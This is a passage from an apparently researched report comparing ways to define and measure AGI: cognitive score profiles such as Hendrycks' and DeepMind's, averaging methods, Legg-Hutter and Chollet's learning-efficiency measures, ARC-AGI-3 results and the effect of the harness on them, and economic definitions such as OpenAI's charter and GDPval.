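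The total also depends on how the definition divides and weights the abilities. Planning is worth one point and calculus two, although planning is surely more central to most people's idea of intelligence. If storage and retrieval counted as a single ability, as in older versions of the theory, there would be nine abilities, and GPT-5 would score 20% on the merged one. Its overall average would rise from 57% to 61%. Aguilera Briones credits the definition with fixing its areas in advance, so that nobody can quietly drop those in which a favoured system is weak. But he adds that adapting the tests, weighting them and certifying the results are all choices made specifically for AI.

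### Scores for newer models

The 57% score is for a model from August 2025, so it is out of date as a measure of AI today. Nobody appears to have published a full set of scores for any model released in 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, published in November 2026, still uses the 2025 figures.

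A newer model could probably earn some of the points GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback on its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra has since done very well on a test that requires this. But adaptation is worth only one point, and even a perfect score for reasoning would have added only three points to GPT-5's total.

Memory storage matters far more to the total, but there is little evidence about it. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd makes an informed guess that GPT-5.4, a model from early 2026, would do better than GPT-5 on memory when it runs inside a harness, but doubts that it would reach 100% on every ability. AGI Society compared Astra's published results with the tests researchers have proposed for AGI and found that some of the proposed dimensions had no direct evaluation.

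Developers do test memory modules, software that stores information for a model and returns it later. *Hippocampus* (2026) evaluates one such module on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two sets of questions about long past conversations. The questions require a system to find one fact, combine several, or work out when something happened. These tests cover part of what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by memory storage, but their list also includes remembering films and page layouts, carrying out a procedure learned earlier in the week, and applying a user's corrections without a reminder. A high score on LoCoMo would therefore justify raising the memory storage score above zero, but not to ten.

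### Combining the scores

In an ordinary average, a high score in one ability can offset a low score in another. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% overall with a zero for memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total that penalises uneven profiles. It uses the generalized mean, a family of averages that differ in how much weight they give to low scores. For ten scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ and an exponent *p*, the formula is:

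M(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. Lowering *p* makes low scores count for more. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, so the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is used instead. At *p* = −1 the result is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores still more weight, and as *p* approaches −∞ the result approaches the lowest score. Scores of 100 and 25 have an arithmetic mean of 62.5, a geometric mean of 50 and a harmonic mean of 40, whereas for two scores of 62.5 all three means are 62.5.

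To avoid choosing a single exponent, Fourati averages M(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which is half the area under the curve between those points.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| *p* = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over the range | 7% | 24% |

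Fourati starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, not 57%. This implies a score of 50% for working memory, although the detailed scores in his appendix give 40%. The difference hardly affects what follows.

GPT-5's zero for memory storage causes a larger problem. Multiplying anything by zero gives zero, so a true geometric mean would be 0% however good the other nine scores were. Fourati prevents this by replacing every zero with one millionth of full marks, which he describes as a minimum detectable competence. With GPT-5's scores written as fractions, the nine that are not zero multiply to:

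0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.009072

- With one millionth in place of the zero, the product is 0.000000009072. Its tenth root is 0.157, which gives Fourati's 16%.
- With 1% in place of the zero, the product is 0.00009072. Its tenth root is 0.394, or about 39%.

The geometric mean therefore rises from 16% to 39% without any change in what GPT-5 can do. The average over the range of exponents is nearly as sensitive, rising from 24% to about 36% when recalculated with the 1% minimum.

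The data give no reason to prefer a minimum score of one millionth to one of 1%. Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points, so each of their ten scores is accurate to about 10% at best, and no test of memory could detect one millionth of a person's ability. A minimum of 5% would be just as defensible and would give a geometric mean of 46%. Fourati also imagines a future model identical to GPT-5 except for a score of 30% on memory storage, and finds that its results improve greatly. Its geometric mean would be 55%. But more than half of that improvement comes from raising the memory score from 0% to 1%, which suggests that the improvement is mostly due to the arbitrary choice of minimum.

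Fourati argues that 24% is the more realistic figure because GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of visual puzzles. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved is not a percentage of human ability, and the two could easily match by coincidence. He also applied the measure to 17 ordinary AI benchmarks, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67%. He acknowledges that such a result cannot reflect abilities the benchmarks leave out.

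His underlying objection is still a good one, since skill at mathematics doesn't help a system remember yesterday's meeting. The choice of average does not affect whether a system is an AGI under the original definition, because every version gives 100% only when all ten scores are 100%. It matters when someone sets a lower pass mark. In Khoja and Hiscott, Khoja estimates a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model with full marks for nine abilities and half marks for memory storage would score exactly 95%. Its geometric mean would be 93%, so the stricter formula would lower its score only slightly. A minimum score for each ability, such as 90%, would rule this model out and needs no formula.

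### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues proposed a framework that produces no total. Their complaint about earlier efforts, including the Hendrycks definition, is that they leave out parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. The framework divides cognition into ten faculties, eight of which are basic:

- perception, or taking in sights, sounds and text;
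- generation, or producing speech, text and actions;
- attention, or concentrating on what matters;
- learning new knowledge and skills;
- memory, or keeping information over time;
- reasoning, or drawing valid conclusions;
- metacognition;
- executive functions, which include planning, suppressing impulses and switching between ways of thinking.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic faculties at once. Many of the faculties appear in the Hendrycks definition only as small parts of other abilities. For example, understanding what other people know is worth two points there.

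An assessment begins with a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out, or kept private, so that developers cannot train models on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format and in how hard people find them. The testers then give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions, including the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a baseline of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who are easier to match than the skilled adults in Google DeepMind's earlier Levels of AGI framework.

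The resulting profile shows, for each faculty, the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each and should do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before concluding anything from this. They do not say which profile makes a system an AGI, so anyone who uses the framework in a contract or forecast has to add a pass mark.

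Few people are above the median on everything, and few would rate as a Competent AGI. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be in the top half on all of them. They are related, so the real proportion is higher.

The percentage of people a system outperforms can also mislead when a task is easy. If 95% of adults get full marks on a memory test, a system with full marks outperforms only 5% of them, and its profile would show a serious weakness that the system doesn't have. Testers can avoid this by including harder tasks or by counting ties in the system's favour, but they need to decide which before they publish a profile.

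The two frameworks also disagree about speed. The Hendrycks test gives it ten of 100 points. Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure speed but do not treat it as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. If the Hendrycks test left out speed, GPT-5 would have scored 54 out of 90, or 60%.

So far the framework has produced new tests but no complete profile of a real system. Burnell and colleagues published profiles of three hypothetical systems. They judged existing tests to be weakest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, and announced a public competition, with $200,000 in prizes, to design better tests of these five faculties. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes an entry that won a prize for testing executive functions. But a profile also requires results from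 a large human sample on all ten faculties, and collecting those is much slower and more expensive than designing a set of puzzles.

### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

A memory test for people is useful because it predicts how well they do on other tasks. Someone who can repeat eight digits backwards can probably also keep track of a complicated conversation, and psychologists know this because they have tested many people on both kinds of task. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A test can have high construct validity for people but low validity for machines, since a machine may reach the same answer in a different way.

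Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known intelligence test, shows a grid of shapes with one missing and asks the person to choose the shape that completes the pattern. Khoja and Hiscott report that the leading models of 2025 did worse than most people when given the images. When the models received the same problems as written descriptions, the best of them scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. The test measures reasoning in people with normal eyesight, but it seems to have measured mainly how well those models could see, so a low score pointed to poor vision more than to poor reasoning.

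Because of this kind of confusion, one weakness can also lower several scores and look like several separate weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the abilities they score depend on each other, and that many of their tasks test more than one. GPT-5 lost points for poor vision in visual processing, in working memory, where some tasks use images, and probably in reasoning and speed.

Other scores are too high. If a model's training data included a test question or something very like it, a correct answer may show only that the model has seen the question before. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions to check for this, and Google DeepMind's private tasks serve the same purpose. Reading scores may also be too high, because people have to recognise letters by sight or touch, while a language model receives text directly, already divided into chunks. Burnell and colleagues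 regard this as an easier version of reading, although the chunking also explains why models have had trouble with spelling. They propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on the page.

A more basic doubt is whether the theory applies to machines. Researchers identified the broad abilities through factor analysis of how people's scores vary together, and machines' scores may not vary in the same way. People who score high on one ability usually score high on the others, and an adult who can do university mathematics can almost certainly remember what happened yesterday. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage. This is strong evidence that at least some of the patterns found in people do not carry over to machines. Hendrycks and colleagues cite some evidence on the other side, from research which found that the abilities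 of many AI systems rise together with the computing power used to train them. But a common cause of improvement does not show that the abilities share a common structure, or allow a tester to infer one ability from another.

Factor analysis also cannot detect an ability that all healthy adults share to about the same degree, because it relies on differences between people. Psychologists had little reason to test whether an adult knows that a conversation continues yesterday's, or notices after a few hours that a plan has stopped making sense. AI agents have failed at things like these. Todd suspects that a system could score 100% on the Hendrycks definition and still not be an AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to turn into a test. If so, a low score on an ability is stronger evidence against a claim of AGI than a perfect total is for it.

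How much each gap matters for practical work is also uncertain. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long projects, and one with poor social understanding to struggle to deal with people, but they say researchers still need to demonstrate these links. They recommend testing a system on its intended job as well as on its cognitive abilities.

### Memory and search outside the model

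A model can compensate for having no lasting memory by keeping notes in a file, and for misremembering facts by looking them up. Its score depends heavily on whether the tester allows this. GPT-5 lost ten points for memory storage and four for hallucinations, so a harness that fully solved both problems would have raised its score from 57% to 71% without any change to the model.

Hendrycks and colleagues regard most such arrangements as "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to hide a weakness. A common one is putting everything that has happened so far into the model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience. They also object to relying on search, because finding a fact in a database is different from learning through experience. A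 tester who counts these workarounds as real abilities will expect AGI too soon.

Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including any tools and modules built into it, because companies often do not disclose how their systems work and the parts may be impossible to separate. Testing the model alone would also give a poor idea of how the product performs in use. And the human brain has specialised parts too, so combining several is not uniquely artificial. They acknowledge that, under this approach, a model appears to become more intelligent when someone builds better software around it, as if owning a calculator made a person cleverer. They also acknowledge that tools can stop a test from measuring what it is meant to measure. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, for example, the test no longer measures its memory. At a minimum, they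 say, the people in the comparison should have the same tools.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Hendrycks and colleagues do not require memories to be stored in a particular place. They suggest that long-term memory might come from a separate module that continually adjusts the model in response to experience. Their example questions also test only what a system does, so a system that read last week's address from a file would answer correctly, and a grader might not be able to tell that it had used one. They doubt, however, that a file will keep working as the amount of information grows.

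A fair test of memory storage would give a system several weeks of varied work, correct some of its mistakes early on, and see whether it avoids them later without a reminder. People use diaries and shopping lists without being thought less intelligent, but they also remember a good deal that they never wrote down and apply it without being asked. If a system can do the same, there is little reason to care whether the memory is inside the model. When testing historical knowledge or mental arithmetic unaided, the tester should remove tools for both machines and people. A published score should state which tools were available for each ability, since a result from a system with notes and search does not apply to the same model without them.

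## Judging a system by how well it learns new tasks

A task list and a cognitive profile both measure the skills a system has when tested, regardless of how it acquired them. A developer with enough money can collect millions of examples of almost any task and train a model to do it well. The model's success is then weak evidence of how it would handle a task for which nobody had collected examples. Some researchers therefore prefer a skill-acquisition definition, which judges a system by how efficiently it learns.

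The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that keeping the test questions secret does not fully solve the problem. The foundation runs a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. The first two, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, use puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The foundation kept the scoring puzzles private so that no model could memorise them. But a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the private puzzles resemble ones the model has already trained on.

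The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tests' colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC puzzles, but it does not show how much they contributed to its score.

### Universal intelligence

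In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that avoids choosing tasks by including all of them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* quotes their informal version, in which intelligence is an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game. The formula is:

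Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program.
- μ is one environment, and Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
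- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for most.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it has to learn how its actions work before it can collect much reward.

Suppose there are only two environments, a simple one that takes 2 bits to describe and a more complex one that takes 5. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32.

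| | Reward in simple environment | Reward in complex environment | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9/4 + 0.1/32 = 0.228 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5/4 + 1.0/32 = 0.156 |

Agent A scores higher because B's perfect result in the complex environment adds only 0.031. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. If another language reversed the two lengths, A would score 0.053 and B would score 0.266. Switching languages provably changes every length by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount may be much larger than the programs for the simplest environments, which carry most of the weight.

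No computer can calculate the real formula. Finding the shortest program for an environment means ruling out every shorter one, but some of those never finish running, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify all such programs. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Researchers can only approximate the formula. The AGI Society lists one attempt, the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, which tests agents in computer-generated interactive environments.

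*AI Must Embrace Specialization* also objects that no agent with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. This would be a serious problem if the formula set a passing score, but it only ranks agents, and it can do that even if none of them gets a perfect score.

### Chollet's definition

Legg and Hutter's formula takes no account of what an agent knew at the start. An agent with the solutions to a million games built in would score well on those games without learning anything. Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* corrects for this by defining intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a stated range of tasks. It depends on three quantities: priors, which are what the system knows before it starts; experience, which is the practice it gets; and generalisation difficulty, which is how far the test differs from that practice. In outline, for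 tasks on which the system reaches the required skill:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

If two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a card game, one after 20 hands and the other after two million, the first is far more intelligent on this measure. Chen and colleagues are right that a slow learner can still become a chess master, but Chollet is measuring how quickly a system learns.

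Chollet's full formula also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. A practical test has to hold prior knowledge roughly constant and count experience in some simple unit.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is an attempt at such a test. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The test consists of 135 small video games that professional designers made for it. Twenty-five are public. ARC Prize uses 55 to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for its annual competition.

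The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use five keys, press an undo button or select a cell. The player gets no instructions and no stated goal beyond winning, and nothing moves until the player acts. Each game has at least six levels. The first are easy, and later ones combine more ideas. To limit the advantage of prior knowledge, the designers used no letters, numbers or cultural symbols such as a green light for "go". A player needs only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and other beings with goals.

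Experience is measured in actions, which include any command that affects the game and any restart of a level, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). Thinking does not count as an action, so a model could spend an hour working out its next move and use only one action.

A level's score is the square of the ratio of the human baseline to the player's number of actions. If the baseline is 20 actions and a model takes 40, it scores (20/40)² = 25%. An unfinished level scores zero. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 6 counts six times as much as level 1. A model that finished only the first four of six levels, taking twice the baseline number of actions on each, would score 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/21, or about 12%.

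In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize says it set the baseline by paying more than 450 members of the public to play at a testing centre in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt at a game they had never seen, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two people finished. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's result, but switched to the median because one lucky run could set the baseline.

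ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave starting scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for the best AI. The human figure is misleading because it means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person could. In ARC Prize's data for the public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and only 2 of 14 players finished bp35, one of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

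A forum user made a similar complaint in *momom2's shortform*, calling the headline comparison "basically p-hacking" and guessing that average people score between 40% and 80%. The criticism is fair, though even 40% was far above 0.26%. If the guess is right, a model scoring close to 100% has also done much better than the average person.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

That happened less than six months later. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that keeps its reasoning between requests. Each score is the best for its harness, and the two come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

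| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same setting, the harnesses differ by at least 35 percentage points. More effort generally helped Astra when it kept losing its earlier reasoning, but made almost no difference otherwise.

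In the run that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is harder to beat than "the median person" suggests, because it leaves out players who got stuck on the level. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even on games it could solve. This was true of programs that try moves at random, but ARC Prize found that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands a game.

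Astra used actions efficiently but was expensive to run. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

### Judging a model or a system

OpenAI had found the cause of the difference in July, while investigating the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness then deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long records instead of deleting their oldest moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

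OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9% figure to say that the model "saturates" the test. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the harness software instead. That goes too far, because the harness contained no information about the games. A model that loses its reasoning after every action also has a handicap that the people in the baseline didn't have, since they could remember their thoughts between moves.

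Some harnesses do account for much of a model's score. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another, according to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program and test them against what happens. ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on public games as evidence of progress towards AGI, because designers can adapt a harness to games they have seen. In Chollet's terms, such a harness supplies priors, so the score partly measures its designers' intelligence.

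Chollet draws the line between harnesses made for the test and general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and this seems right. It makes 99.9% a fair score for the system OpenAI sells, which is what Burnell and colleagues think testers should assess. The 62.7% score is more useful for comparing models, since every company's model gets the same simple interface. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, but still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games through the simple interface, relying on whatever notes it chooses to keep.

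The choice of harness can change which model comes first. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all from November 2026. But *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2% on the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%.

Much cheaper systems have improved too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with an openly available model, a single graphics processor and no internet access. During play, it learned only by writing confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs into its own files. Frieder credits the result to a combination of many design choices, so this score reflects the whole system, not just the model, even more clearly than Astra's does.

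### Why a perfect score does not prove AGI

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that the model is AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize warned that a top score would not prove that a system is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and a person can finish most of them in a few minutes. Real work often lacks such rules and goals, and may require people to remember what they learned months earlier. Astra's score is strong evidence that it can learn one kind of unfamiliar task efficiently, but ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a person can acquire.

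The test is better at showing that a system isn't AGI than at showing that it is. While developing the test, ARC Prize wrote of the gap between human and AI learning that "as long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI". A system that needs far more practice than people on simple games doesn't meet the definition, whatever else it can do. A system that passes could still fall short for other reasons.

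The score also doesn't show how much Astra had learned beforehand. Chollet's definition divides by priors and experience, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the experience a player gains during the game. ARC Prize made the private games unlike the public ones and tries to exclude systems prepared specially for the test. However, its report on Astra does not cover the model's training data, so readers cannot rule out practice on thousands of similar games, a problem ARC Prize suspected with the earlier puzzles.

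ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, according to Faisal. ARC Prize describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target and expects to keep replacing its tests. Replacing them suits research, but a contract or forecast that refers to "ARC-AGI" should name the version, the set of games and the harness.

### Is generality always relative to a set of tasks?

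Legg and Hutter weight environments by simplicity, Chollet specifies a range of tasks, and ARC Prize uses its own games, so each measure depends on the tasks or environments chosen. Angshul Majumdar's *The Relativity of AGI* argues more generally that a system can be AGI only relative to a family of tasks, the probability of meeting each one, a scoring method, and a limit on resources such as time and computing power. It argues that a claim that omits these is undefined rather than false.

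Majumdar is right about this, and the point also applies to Legg and Hutter's formula, because its weights depend on the choice of programming language. But the remedy is to state the tasks and conditions. Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from being AGI, and that no computable procedure can reliably certify AGI. Those two claims would be more damaging if true.

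Whether the claim about small changes holds depends on what "small" means. One of Majumdar's measures, total variation distance, is roughly the share of tasks replaced. If scores run from 0 to 1, replacing 5% of the tasks can lower an average by at most 0.05. A system that averages 0.90 against a pass mark of 0.80 would still pass, so only systems very close to the pass mark are fragile in this sense. The paper's other measure, Wasserstein distance, also counts a change as small if every task changes slightly. A system could then pass an exam but fail it after someone reworded each question. Testers can check for this by rewording the questions.

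The claim about certification draws on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. Under this theorem, no program can examine every possible program and always decide correctly whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what the program does and some programs have it while others don't. This rules out a perfect, universal AGI detector. People can still reach a well-supported verdict on one system, just as engineers can prove that a particular program will never crash although no method works for all programs. A tester can give the system a finite list of tasks, with a time limit on each, and count the passes. As with any exam, performance on tasks outside the list remains uncertain.

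### Are people general?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization*, Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two co-authors argue that human intelligence is not general. They say that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and that people overlook their weaknesses because they don't notice what they are missing. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever, who plays far worse than an ordinary chess program and is called good at chess only because people compare him with other people.

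Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every problem.

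They are right about the fraction, but the theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, most of which have no learnable pattern and would be useless to solve. An AGI that matched people across the range of things people can learn would be enormously important even if that range were a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Chollet had already written that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction, but their objection is mainly to the word "general", and a definition that specifies the human range avoids it.

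Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, which means AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people cannot. They suggest judging it by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. This has an advantage over copying human abilities, since there is no reason to build a machine that is as weak at chess as a person. But the standard is much more demanding than matching people, and someone still has to decide which tasks are important. Goldfeder and colleagues reject OpenAI's definition because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks, but measuring how quickly a system learns "anything important" would also require one.

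## Judging a system by the paid work it can replace

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Goldfeder and colleagues reject this definition. Unlike Chollet's definition, it does not depend on how a system acquired its skills.

According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), new principles from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, deal less with a future AGI and more with the present. But OpenAI's 2018 wording is still the best-known definition of AGI based on replacing paid work, and almost every word of it needs interpreting.

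### The charter definition, term by term

- "Highly autonomous" suggests that nobody directs each step, but the charter sets no length of time and no limit on supervision. An AI that prepares tax returns for an accountant to check and sign is useful without being very autonomous.
- "Systems" is plural. One program for bookkeeping, another for translation and several hundred more could meet the definition together, although few researchers would call such a bundle general.
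- "Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. On a strict reading a tie is not enough. Nor is work that is slightly worse at a hundredth of the price, which many employers would prefer.
- "Humans" might be average workers in the occupation, the best ones, or whoever an employer could hire at the going wage.
- "Most" presumably means more than half, but it could be half of all tasks, hours, jobs or wages.
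- "Economically valuable" is usually taken to mean paid. A parent and a nanny may do the same work, and only the nanny's appears in wage statistics.
- "Work" could mean tasks or whole jobs. If every job consisted of ten tasks and AI could do nine of them, it would do 90% of the tasks and none of the jobs. The charter also makes no exception for physical work.

### Able to do the work, cheaper at it, or doing it

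"Outperform" refers to ability, but it is often confused with two other claims, that AI does the work more cheaply than people and that it has already taken the work over. A system may translate contracts well but cost more than a translator once a lawyer has checked the result. Even a cheaper system may go unused because a court accepts only sworn translators. The Levels of AGI framework avoids this last problem by requiring only that a system be able to do the work, not that it be deployed.

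Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by a cognitive profile and use a separate term, "replacement AI", for the economic idea. Replacement AI does almost all tasks better and more affordably than people, which would make human labour economically obsolete. This definition covers cost as well as ability, and it is much stricter than the charter's because it requires "almost all" rather than "most". Under these definitions, AGI could exist for years before replacement AI, for example if it were expensive to run or if robots worked poorly.

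Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing AI in a real market. As Fortune (2023) describes it, an AI receives $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million by inventing a product, planning an online business, finding manufacturers and listing the item for sale. Information Age's *A new Turing Test should see if AI can make money* quotes Suleyman as wanting to know whether the AI can make "a meaningful impact in the world". He did not present this as a test of whether a machine is intelligent "as such".

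The test requires far more autonomy than an exam does, and it measures what a system achieves, not just what it could achieve. But Hackaday's *The Turing Test Is Dead, Long Live the Turing Test* (2023) objects that a simple script for choosing mutual funds could make the same money given enough time, and that most people would fail. Suleyman's version rules out the script by requiring a product, and at a return of 7% a year the script would need 34 years anyway. A tester would still have to set a deadline and limit the number of attempts, since someone who launches 500 AI-run shops may get one lucky success. The objection about people is harder to answer, because most competent employees could not turn $100,000 into $1 million. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a system cannot do most paid work, and passing it would show ability in only one kind of business.

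### How the choice of work changes the answer

Suppose an assessor divides an invented economy into three kinds of work and estimates how much of each an AI does better than people.

| Kind of work | Share of all wages | Share of it that AI does better | Contribution to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| Manual and care work | 35% | 10% | 3.5% |
| Mixed work | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
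| **Total** | **100%** | | **48%** |

If "most" means more than 50% of wages, this AI is not AGI. If the assessor leaves out manual and care work, the remaining work accounts for 65% of wages. The AI is better at work that accounts for 44.5 of those 65 points, or 68%, so it would then count as AGI.

Weighting by number of workers instead of wages would also change the result, since office workers tend to earn more. If office workers made up 30% of the workforce, manual and care workers 45% and the rest 25%, coverage would be 41%. If a job counted only when the AI was better at every part of it, coverage could be close to zero, because the 20% of office work that AI does badly may be spread across all office jobs.

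The AI itself also affects wages. Work that a machine does cheaply loses much of its market value, so the total against which the assessor measures the AI keeps changing. Suppose competition cuts the price of everything the AI does better by 90%, and customers buy the same amount as before. For every $100 that people used to spend on work, the AI's part shrinks from $48 to $4.80, while the other $52 stays the same. The AI's share falls from 48% to 8% ($4.80 out of $56.80), which puts it much further from the threshold even though it is as capable as before. If customers instead bought ten times as much of the cheaper work, its share would stay at 48%.

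Economic statisticians usually solve this by fixing the weights in a base year, and a contract could do the same by specifying, say, 2025 wages. But old weights become misleading too. Most Americans worked on farms around 1800, so by the weights of that time, tractors and combine harvesters took over much of the economy's work long ago. A definition meant to last for decades therefore needs a rule for updating its weights.

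### GDPval: comparing finished work

OpenAI's own *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the benchmark that comes closest to testing the charter's definition. It covers the highest-earning, mostly digital occupations in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US economic output. These 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or set of slides. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

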